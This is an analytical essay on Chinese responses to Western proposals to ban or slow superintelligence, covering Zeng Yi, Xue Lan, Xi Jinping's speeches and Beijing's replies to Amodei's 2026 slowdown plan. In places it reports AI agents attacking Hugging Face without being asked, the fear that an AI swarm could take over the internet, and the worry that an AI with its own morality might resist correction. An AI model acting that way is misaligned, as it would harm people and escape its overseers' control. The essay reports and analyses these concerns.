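Zhang Peng's signature is the most surprising of the three. The Future of Life Institute looked for signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu, and Zhang, who heads Zhipu, was the only company head it found. Its comparison mentions no one else from Zhipu. Fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had. Perhaps junior engineers in China had not heard of the statement, or thought such gestures were for people with more protection.

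Three weeks before the statement appeared, Zhang was asked about superintelligence at the launch of his company's model GLM-4.6. He called the concept too vague to give a timeline for, according to *China AI start-up downplays artificial superintelligence*, a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE. He expected that by 2030 AI might surpass people "in one or several aspects" but still fall far short in many others.

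Zhang may have signed out of conviction. He had supported limits on frontier AI well before the October statement. He signed the Beijing dialogue's red lines in March 2024, according to the participant list of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and his company signed the global call. His remarks at the launch are consistent with this explanation, since a person can have no idea when superintelligence will arrive and still want nobody to build it unsafely. But the remarks raise a difficulty for the ban, because a regulator needs to know what it is prohibiting and Zhang had just said that the concept was vague.

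Another possibility is that he signed because he had almost nothing to lose. If his forecast was right, the AI of 2030 would not meet the statement's definition, and the ban would not affect Zhipu for at least four years. Even then, it would first affect the companies ahead of Zhipu, most of them American. But this does not explain why he was alone in signing, since the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba had just as little to lose and apparently didn't sign.

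Reputation abroad could explain the difference. Zhipu's overseas revenue had started to grow, and the company was competing with OpenAI for business customers. In June 2025 OpenAI had described Zhipu as part of Beijing's effort to spread Chinese AI around the world. Zhang replied that the company was "flattered" and that its expansion was "normal business". Foreign customers wary of buying from a Chinese laboratory might be reassured to see its chief executive on a list with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Scholars face a similar suspicion. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds it plausible that some Chinese experts speak about AI safety largely to place themselves among a far-sighted global elite. It also argues, however, that intellectuals have considerable freedom while the leadership has not settled its view, so their statements are some guide to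 what they think.

The signature brought Zhang little publicity. The institute's newsletter mentioned him in half a sentence, beside Emad Mostaque, founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Asia Business Daily named the two Tsinghua professors but not him. Signing also carried some risk, because his company had filed papers in April for a stock market listing in mainland China, and investors in AI companies do not usually want the most ambitious version of the product banned. Reputation alone is therefore not a convincing explanation. Most likely, Zhang took the danger seriously enough to sign and expected, based on his own forecast, that his company would not have to change anything.

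The statement did not require Zhipu to change anything, and the company went on developing its GLM models. The next issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had released security assessments of 15 open-source coding models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu). The academy could test these models without the companies' help, so the assessment is not evidence of unusual caution at Zhipu. Nobody can switch off a model once it has been downloaded. This hardly matters for a coding assistant, but a developer that releases its models openly would have to stop doing so long before they approached the capabilities described in the statement.

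Zhang also signed as an individual, but Zhipu signed the red lines call as a company. A commitment by Zhipu to stop work at a stated capability would have been much better evidence of conviction than his signature.

### How China received the statement

No Chinese ministry is known to have commented on the statement in the weeks after its release. The best evidence is Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, which follows officials, standards bodies and experts, and has a section for expert views on AI risk. Issue 23, which covers late September to the beginning of November, does not mention the statement. Concordia AI, whose head signed the Shanghai dialogue statement, would surely have reported a ministry's support, but it might have left out a curt answer at a press briefing. The issue does not cover the rest of November or December.

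Chinese officials had opportunities to respond to the statement. Six days after it appeared, China revised its Cybersecurity Law, adding an article under which the state will support AI research, supply data and computing power, and improve risk monitoring and safety oversight. Legislators had no doubt settled the wording beforehand, and the newsletter notes that the article puts no new binding duties on developers. At the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea a few days later, Xi Jinping said AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction" and promoted China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization. He did not address whether some AI development should be forbidden.

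The Chinese experts in the same issue also preferred to manage the risk. Legal scholars who had drafted proposals for a Chinese AI law, together with employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in the journal *Science* that China's rules help innovation by exempting research and open-source models. For frontier models they suggested "a more cautious approach" and better evidence from developers that their safety measures work. Li Yan, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, warned in an interview about losing control of self-learning systems. She also accused Washington of waging a "tech war" and concluded that the world must balance security and development. None of these experts was answering the October statement, but their positions leave little room for a ban. Anyone who shares Li's view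 of the United States would also ask who would make American laboratories obey it.

Published criticism that directly addressed the statement treated it as a foreign concern. A commentary in Asia Times, an English-language site based in Hong Kong, described the signatories as "mostly Western" and contrasted their worries with a Chinese discourse in which AI is primarily a tool. The signatories were mostly Western, but the contrast is weaker than it appears. The statement also calls for AI to remain a tool, and Yao and the two Zhangs evidently did not consider that position foreign to China. A stronger point would have been that few people in Chinese public life were discussing a ban.

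RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported the statement on the day of its release. Its headline described the signatories as urging "caution", but its first sentence reported that they wanted to end the development of superintelligent AI. That sentence named Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, who would hardly have suggested to a Hong Kong reader any connection with Chinese science.

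Mainland coverage of the statement in the last months of 2025 is harder to trace. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) shows that Chinese technology media often pass on Western warnings faithfully. For example, AI Era, an influential WeChat account, summarised a long essay by Amodei on the risks of AI within a day in January 2026, earnestly and without hostility. Such outlets probably did not ignore an appeal signed by Yao, but their treatment of Amodei's essay does not show how they presented it.

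The clearest reference in state media came almost four months after the release. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published on 12 February, opens with an editor's note about an open letter "issued months ago" that called for a temporary "prohibition". The editors put that word in quotation marks and added "temporary", which the statement does not contain. This makes an open-ended ban sound more like the six-month pause of 2023. They wrote that the letter was supported by "some scientists, including artificial intelligence pioneers", but did not mention that one of these pioneers was Chinese. The note introduced a *People's Daily* commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, which gave the idea of slowing down far more space than the statement had received.

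## Calls to slow down in party media and scientists' forums, January to August 2026

In 2026, Chinese scientists and leaders complained that AI was moving faster than the rules for it. Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping asked for better governance. Zeng Yi also wanted developers to slow down, as he said in an interview that *China Daily* introduced with a note about a temporary "prohibition".

### "Better slow than sorry"

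*China Daily* published the interview online on 12 February and in print the next day. Peng Fei, a commentator at *People's Daily*, asked the questions, but *China Daily* printed only Zeng's answers, which read like a short essay.

Zeng begins by defining artificial general intelligence as a tool with broad uses that comes close to human intelligence or matches it. Superintelligence, by his definition, would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living being, with its own consciousness and with thoughts that people often could not follow or control. The Future of Life Institute's October statement requires only that a system outperform people at cognitive tasks. A company could therefore build a system that met the institute's definition and argue, perhaps correctly, that it fell outside Zeng's because it was not conscious.

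He worries mainly about uncertainty. People hope a superintelligence would be "super-altruistic", but it might be "super-malevolent". Even without malice, its abilities could turn a small mismatch between its goals and human values into a catastrophe.

Zeng concludes that safety must come first in the development of superintelligence. He says developers should build safety in from the start and not lower the guardrails for fear of making the model less capable. He thinks engineers can handle disinformation and leaks of private data by repeatedly attacking a model, repairing it and testing it again. But he expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, the current method of teaching human values, to fail with a superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Zeng doesn't explain his doubt, but the usual reason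 is that people cannot reliably rate the work of something much cleverer than themselves.

He would rather have the AI develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own. This is the weakest step in his argument, because nobody knows how to make that happen, and an AI that had worked out its own morality might resist correction when people thought it was wrong. Chinese official texts call for AI that always stays under human control, and an AI with its own conscience might not.

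Zeng thinks one country could build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everybody would take international cooperation. He wants an effective international institution, and names the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance as beginnings. He argues that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent "reckless" development of superintelligence while there are no rules. These countries include China, although a reader in Beijing could easily take him to mean the United States.

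Near the end he recommends official Chinese ideas to the world: a community with a shared future for humanity, a similar community for cyberspace, the coordination of development and safety, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. He then ends the interview by recommending slowing down "a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety", because chasing quick success could end in an irreversible disaster.

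Zeng listed official ideas first and called for a slowdown in his last sentence. This order was a sensible way to get the call into print, and it makes slowing down look like an application of state policy. But none of those ideas includes a slowdown, so an official could accept every initiative on the list and reject the last sentence. Zeng had also put safety first, which the formula about development and safety does not do.

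Zeng does not say which laboratories should slow down, at what threshold, for how long, or how compliance would be checked. The October statement sets two conditions for ending its ban, scientific consensus and public support, and Lin spelled out both in *失控AI恐致人類滅絕* for Chinese-language readers of the Taiwanese financial site Anue. Zeng mentions neither. His proposal is closest to pacing, though much vaguer than the American proposals later in the year.

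He had been firmer three years earlier. When Shen (2023) interviewed him for *Wenhui Bao*, he called the six-month pause "necessary" because companies were experimenting too early and too aggressively, before anyone was ready for the risks. He also thought AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. In 2023 he was talking about models that companies were about to train, and in 2026 about a superintelligence that did not exist, so his later call to slow "a bit" may not be a retreat.

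The translation makes the comparison harder. China Daily ran the interview under the heading "From the Press", which suggests that a Chinese version came out first, but it gives no date or headline for one. Its editors wrote that Zeng "spoke to" a *People's Daily* commentator, which does not establish that *People's Daily* printed the interview. The English phrase is therefore weak evidence of how strongly Zeng put the point in Chinese. Peng's job title does not settle the matter either, because he was interviewing Zeng, not writing a commentary for the paper.

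### The disclaimer

The editor's note ends: "The views don't necessarily represent those of China Daily." The paper prints this sentence above many interviews that it takes from other outlets, so it is weak evidence that the editors were nervous about Zeng in particular.

The disclaimer appears in China Daily's *Openness and cooperation key for AI development* (2025), an interview with Qi Guojun of Westlake University, and *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), where the engineer Wu Hequan discusses the risks of AI agents. It also appears in the newspaper's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), an interview with Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, about a goal from the government's annual work report. The editors had no reason to distance themselves from that goal, so the disclaimer is evidently routine.

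Publishing an interview with Zeng did not mean that the paper endorsed his view. In April 2023, China Daily had called for a "suspension button" in an opinion piece under its own name, so the 2026 interview showed less editorial support, even though its interviewer came from a higher-ranking paper. The headlines on Wu's and Li's interviews, nine days apart in March, both called for human control, a common theme by then. Neither headline called for a slowdown.

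### Zeng Yi and Xue Lan at the Capitol

Zeng spoke more bluntly to an American audience. On the evening of 29 April, US senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public discussion of about 75 minutes at the Capitol in Washington, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Zeng and Xue Lan joined online from China, where it was already 30 April, the date given in Chinese accounts. The other guests were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who initiated the 2023 extinction statement.

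The newsletter Pekingnology published a full transcript of the event as *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders opened by reading from the March 2023 pause letter and complained that no pause had followed, so the Chinese guests knew the subject was open for discussion.

Zeng's first answer is good evidence that he had also signed the October statement calling for a ban. The press and the Future of Life Institute had named only Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Peng among its Chinese signatories. Zeng said that he, Tegmark and Xue had put forward "the superintelligence statement" together, and continued, "When we say that we should stop superintelligence". He then repeated a comment he said he had made online, that there was no scientific evidence and no practical way to keep superintelligence from bringing catastrophic risk.

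The evidence that Xue signed the statement is weaker, because it rests on a loosely worded sentence by someone else. Xue spoke soon afterwards and neither corrected him nor mentioned the statement. If Xue did sign, the chairman of China's national expert committee on AI governance has endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence.

Zeng described two ways people could lose control. They might hand decisions to an AI from the start, or they might fail to notice when they ought to step in, because the system works too fast or its behaviour is too hard to interpret. He was nearly as worried about present-day AI. He said that companies encourage people to believe their models understand things and have feelings, and that people who believe this will trust the models where they shouldn't.

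Zeng also doubted that anyone could make AI completely safe. Early in the twentieth century, David Hilbert hoped for a consistent system of rules that could settle every mathematical question, but Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that no such system exists. Zeng inferred that a mathematical proof of "100% safe AI" may be impossible too.

That is right about a general method that would have to judge every possible program. But engineers can still prove things about a particular program they designed with the proof in mind, as they already do for some small, critical software. Zeng called his conclusion "a scientific fact" but then said only that provable safety "may not apply", and the more cautious wording is better.

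A ban that lasted until somebody proved safety might never end. The October statement requires scientific consensus instead of proof. Zeng wanted to "maximize the level of safety before we move up", so he evidently expected people to move up at some point. When Krueger predicted that a superintelligence would probably treat humans as humans treat other species, Zeng disagreed and said it could become "super altruistic" if people first learned to treat animals better. He added that he was not against powerful AI, only its current design.

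Xue, more of a policy analyst, judged international efforts "not enough and not very effective". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, rivalry between the major AI countries, and the "pacing problem", meaning that technology changes faster than governance. His use of "pacing" differs from the later American one. He wanted governments to act sooner and accept imperfect rules.

Xue said that Chinese regulators issue rules quickly and revise them later, work with companies instead of chasing them, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. This approach leaves little room for a moratorium, since a halt on all frontier training is about the heaviest measure a regulator could impose. Xue admitted that the system had weaknesses but praised it for supporting China's AI progress.

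Krueger said the American government had never proposed to China that the two countries stop AI together, and that governments "absolutely need to stop it". Sanders then asked what history could teach about countries facing an existential crisis, and invited his guests in China, Zeng and Xue, to answer first. Neither replied to Krueger's suggestion. Zeng talked about Chinese rules to protect children from humanlike chatbots, about keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, and about the need for "implementable" action. Xue rejected the idea of an AI race between the two countries and proposed joint work on safety standards and on helping poorer countries.

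Zeng supported stopping superintelligence, at least until there was a way to make it safe. Neither man called for a pause in training the models of 2026.

### How the two countries received the panel

American critics had objected to the guests before the discussion began. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports criticism from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Sanders answered that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists could sit down with scientists. Fox News described Xue as a professor at "the CCP-funded Tsinghua University", while Sanders introduced him as a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington.

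Pekingnology quotes Bessent's objection that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's cooperation "fantasy" dangerous. Neither reaction had much to do with the two men's requests for UN guardrails, shared standards and safety research. *Responsible Statecraft*, the magazine of an American think tank that favours military restraint, was friendlier and reported the panel's hope that the coming summit between Trump and Xi would bring some progress.

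Sanders went further than any of his Chinese guests. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on 3 September he announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and again demanded a pause in advanced AI development. Zeng hoped for a benevolent superintelligence eventually, so he had not argued for a permanent ban.

In China, Xue's own institute at Tsinghua publicised the event twice. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) appeared on 6 May, with a headline that also urged global cooperation. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) followed a week later. The two pieces open almost identically, with a "joint warning" about existential risk, but the later headline mentions neither the risk nor the Capitol. The coverage shows that a prominent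 state university was comfortable publicising existential risk and presented cooperation as the answer. It is not a sign of official approval, because the institute was advertising its dean's work.

### London and the turn to misuse

By then, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were signing a different kind of statement. The one they agreed with Bengio, Russell and others at the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety, in London, dealt mostly with people who use AI to carry out attacks. Tsinghua University announced it on 3 June in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Safe AI Forum and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the three-day meeting. The forum's head, Fynn Heide, had already taken a delegation to Yao's college in March.

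The signatories forecast that, on current trends, non-state groups with "minimal technical capacity" would within a year have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had at the time. They thought societies were unprepared for this and that the risk of biological misuse would soon follow. They asked states to treat both as a common threat, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen safeguards on frontier models and get better at testing them.

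The forecast's deadline makes it more useful than most warnings, but it will be hard to score, because "certain" state-level capabilities could require as little as one borrowed hacking technique or as much as an attack on a power grid. In July the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, gave some support for the forecast's general direction. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise the panel's finding that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. This is not fully independent confirmation, because Bengio was involved in both the forecast and the panel's text.

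The emphasis in London differed greatly from that of earlier dialogues. The 2024 Venice meeting focused on enforcing the "AI development red lines" from the Beijing meeting, IT-Online reported. In Shanghai in 2025, the signatories treated loss of control as an already visible danger. In London, according to Tsinghua University, loss of control was one of the "broader set of challenges ahead", and cyberattacks were a warning of what might follow.

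The dialogues had never asked for a general halt, but the part of their programme that could have stopped an individual developer, such as the Oxford shutdown rule, grew weaker. The London measures mostly protect the targets of attacks or delay a model's release, and a company can keep training its next model during the delay.

The change made sense. Attacks using AI were a more immediate threat than superintelligence, and stopping hackers is easier to propose to Washington and Beijing together because neither government has to admit that its own laboratories are the danger.

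Chinese developers may nevertheless find the London programme more awkward than the 2023 pause, which would hardly have affected them. Many of them release their models for anyone to download, and users can then remove the safeguards. If unskilled attackers are the main worry, a capable open model is an obvious tool for them. Xi was about to promote open release in Shanghai, but Yao and Zhang had signed a statement whose reasoning supports limiting it.

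### Li Qiang in Dalian and Xi Jinping in Shanghai

In June Li Qiang addressed the World Economic Forum's "Summer Davos" meeting in Dalian. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he called the speed of technological progress "unprecedented" and credited AI with improving "innovation efficiency". He also warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses" and said, "If governance in this area fails to keep pace, there could be serious consequences."

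In his speech, Premier Li described the same pacing problem as Xue. He said the difficulty was the speed of the technology and proposed that governance should catch up. His phrase also covered technology in general, and "losing control" of it could mean that governments fail to regulate it, even if machines still obey people.

Xi was more specific on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the second of his four points, on safety, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, official English text). His 2023 initiative had included that requirement, but the conference's 2025 action plan had left it out. Near the end of the speech, he said that with AI "advancing at a staggering speed", governments must "constantly refine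 measures to forestall loss of control".

He was at least as clear about development. His first point was that countries should "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He put the core industries of China's smart economy at a trillion yuan or more, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He ended even the paragraph on safety with a complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, presumably aimed at American export controls.

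Three years earlier, at the Security Council, Zhang Jun had compared AI to a horse that might bolt. Xi also compared AI to a horse, but he wanted a "fine steed" that "gallops with both speed and stability".

Specialists disagreed about how much of Xi's speech was new. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin wrote that it was his first known use of *shikong*, "loss of control", about AI in particular. At a Politburo session in January, he had applied the idea to future technologies in general. She also noted his phrase "inherent and secondary risks", which could mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as misuse. But she was not convinced that Chinese leaders share Western researchers' fears. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control, in which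 people keep their judgment and power.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, attributed the change to Chinese models catching up with American ones. In her view, a country near the frontier gains more from showing that it shares international concerns, and she gave the signatories of the red lines call as an example of the audience Beijing had in mind. If she is right, the scientists' appeals affected official language by making it useful abroad to show concern about safety, whether or not officials accepted their arguments. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish, but took the speech as a sign that Beijing was not ready to give up open-source AI. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model at the time of the conference.

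American advocates of stopping superintelligence quoted the same speech. MIRI, which supports international limits on AI, opened its July memo on promising Chinese statements with Xi's words about loss of control and also quoted Zeng and Xue from the Sanders panel. The memo is fair evidence of Chinese willingness to talk, but it leaves out the galloping steed and the appeal for open source, which readers need to judge whether Beijing might agree to a halt.

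Party newspapers did not treat the speech as a reason to slow down. The overseas edition of People's Daily (2026) asked an academic, Zhu Konglin, about Xi's question of how people should get along with "thinking machines". Zhu wanted society to set a red line before the technology develops at high speed, so that AI always serves people and never dominates them. This is a moral principle compatible with rapid development, whereas the Beijing scientists' red lines were abilities that a regulator could test for. In *Global Times*, Lin and Chen interviewed Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute. He warned that robots and other physical AI could make far more dangerous mistakes than chatbots, and concluded that people needed to get better at oversight.

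The international bodies that Zeng had hoped for were also taking shape that month, though none could make anyone slow down. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN scientific panel deliberately made no policy recommendations, and that the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, so far has a mandate for only one more session. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization started in Shanghai with 29 signatory countries, and Xi presented it as an answer to the developing world's call for AI development and governance.

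### The appeals of July 2026

Two more international appeals came out that month. One was the Rome Declaration, issued on 16 July by participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that they wanted a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command, and measures to prevent fully automated self-improvement by AI unless people can monitor the systems and "if needed, to halt" them. Chinese scientists had signed a very similar text in Beijing in 2024, and Zhang Jun's stop button rests on the same idea, so a Chinese academic would not have found the declaration hard to sign.

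Clarke names no signatory from a Chinese institution, but this is weak evidence that no Chinese scientist signed, because she names few people. She puts attendance at more than 200 and mentions AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the AI company employees' letter on preparing for a slowdown, followed at the end of July. Clarke counts more than 1,300 signatories and again names no Chinese signatory. Even if there were none, that would reveal little about Chinese opinion. The international effort that the letter asked for would need China, but an engineer at Alibaba or Moonshot who agreed with the whole letter would have had to petition the US government to sign it.

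## Beijing's answer to the American slowdown proposals, September to December 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked companies to begin slowing down AI development, six weeks after American AI employees had asked Washington to prepare for a slowdown. He also urged the United States to keep advanced chips away from China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay. In September, Chinese officials, newspapers and experts argued mostly about the measures against their own industry, and less about the proposal to develop AI more slowly. The clearest Chinese case against slowing down itself came in December, at a forum in Hong Kong.

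### Amodei's plan and the American lead

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

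His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

China comes into the plan before that last step, because Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply to the essay, quotes his reasoning. If the American companies slowed by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could overtake them, which would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expects those projects to take safety risks that American companies are carefully avoiding. Even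 if nothing went wrong, he thinks, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, lists his measures: restrict sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop smugglers, close off remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. He thought these could widen the lead over the next three to five years. He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers.

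The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article, finds an unresolved tension in asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. On Amodei's reasoning the two requests fit together, since each month of lead gives American companies a month to work on safety without being overtaken. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. The present lead would therefore cover about half of the one year at the low end of Amodei's range. To get the rest he needed either the controls or China's agreement to slow down too.

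So Beijing had good reason to treat the controls as a central part of the proposal, but less reason to treat them as American policy. According to NDTV, President Trump kept export controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that Beijing avoided to build up its own industry. His administration had also refrained from sanctioning Chinese companies that had systematically distilled American models. Amodei was asking for a harder line than his government was taking, and for a slowdown that Trump rejected.

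### The replies of September

The highest-ranking reply came from the foreign ministry. On Monday 14 September, a reporter asked the ministry's Guo Jiakun about the slowdown debate. According to the *Global Times* article by Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Guo said that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper efforts at sound global governance.

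As Qi reports it, Guo's answer does not mention chips, distillation or whether anybody should slow down. "Fear-mongering" more naturally refers to fear of China, because Guo mentioned it alongside confrontation and competition. The ministry was also already in a dispute with Anthropic, having recently objected to "smears" in a separate report by the company about alleged China-linked activities. Guo could instead have meant fear of AI. If so, his view was close to that of Trump, who on the same day blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about the technology.

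*Global Times* was much harsher in an editorial that Reuters reported the same day (*China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers and to shut China out of global governance. The editors argued that excluding China from innovation would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development". They took a phrase that Xi Jinping had applied to AI in July and used it to argue for including China, but did not ask whether slower development might reduce the same risk.

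*Global Times* also interviewed three researchers for a report that day, which Stan (2026) summarises in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. His main objection, a reasonable one, was that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to slow China down by force in the meantime. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue Lan is dean, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI in Shenzhen, focused on how Anthropic described itself. He said that once people believe AI will settle national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

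*China Daily* published a commentary after Altman and Musk had backed the essay but before a planned US-China dialogue on AI safety, so probably in mid-September. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* calls the newspaper the party's official English mouthpiece, which overstates its status. According to the commentary, the American companies want to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compares their proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it ends more warmly than the *Global Times* editorial, recommending that the two countries cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

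On 16 September Qi quoted three more experts, none of whom works mainly on AI safety. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, argued that leaders in any race want the others to slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation said the idea reflected zero-sum thinking that risked splitting the global supply chain.

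Stan also reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". This would matter because the ministry administers China's export controls. Her source is *Global Times*, but Qi's article in the same newspaper two days later quotes the foreign ministry's reply and none from the commerce ministry. Zhou Mi's academy belongs to the commerce ministry, so a journalist could easily have mistaken a researcher's remark for the ministry's, though this is a guess. Without the statement on the ministry's own site, it can't be counted as an official position.

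### "You want everyone else to slow down"

Ma's argument about leaders fits the chip controls well, since they would hold Chinese companies back with little harm to American developers. It fits the slowdown less well, because that would apply to American companies first. If they slowed by as much as Amodei allows, they would lose their entire lead over their Chinese competitors. A company that only wanted others to stop would have had no reason to propose this.

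Ma and Qi thought the Americans were nervous because China was catching up, and Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI. Both measures of the gap can be right, because a small difference in scores can take months of work to close, especially near the top of a test. The gap is narrow enough to worry an American company, but a lead of six and a half months would still give the United States some room to slow down.

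Amodei has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Chinese companies give comparable ones away, and a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's revenue as well as American security. The New Indian Express reported that the company was preparing for a stock market listing that was expected to value it at more than two trillion dollars. This doesn't show that he is wrong about the risks, but it gives Chinese readers a fair reason to discount the part of his argument that hurts his competitors.

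The best support for Ma's suspicion comes from ChinaTalk, which was trying to persuade Americans that they could slow down without an agreement. It compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who ride behind the leader and face less wind. These laboratories use distillation, adopt methods that American laboratories have already proven, train on similar data more cheaply, and read American researchers' blog posts. If this is worth about six months of progress to them, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries may hardly change. The Americans could even gain ground, since they would go on building in private.

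Restrictions on computing power, or on using AI to do AI research, would have greater drawbacks. ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

If the estimates are roughly right, American companies could slow their releases without weakening their position much, and Chinese companies would slow down too, even if nobody asked them to. That is a better argument than the ones *Global Times* printed. But to use it, the newspaper would have had to admit that Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, in the same weeks it was celebrating how quickly Chinese companies were catching up.

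Qi also makes the broader claim that Amodei and the American officials who rejected a moratorium share the goal of containing China. Amodei and the officials do want the United States to stay ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the importance of staying ahead of China. But the officials disagree with Amodei about whether American companies should slow down, and Trump was more willing than Amodei to sell chips to China. By treating these differences as superficial, Qi's article gives Chinese readers no reason to care which side wins, although the outcome would matter a good deal to any future agreement.

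### "No company will actually slow down"

Ma also predicted that the proposal would come to nothing, whatever its merits, because companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Hongyi, by contrast, had argued in 2023 that slowing was dangerous.

By the end of November there was some evidence against him. Altman and Amodei both wrote that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. These are the companies' own accounts, and six weeks is short compared with a lead of six months or more. A company could also call an ordinary delay a sacrifice. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with its embedded evaluators, so outsiders may eventually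 be able to check some of these claims.

Ma's prediction is therefore wrong as he stated it. A weaker version, that no company will slow down enough to lose its place, has not been tested.

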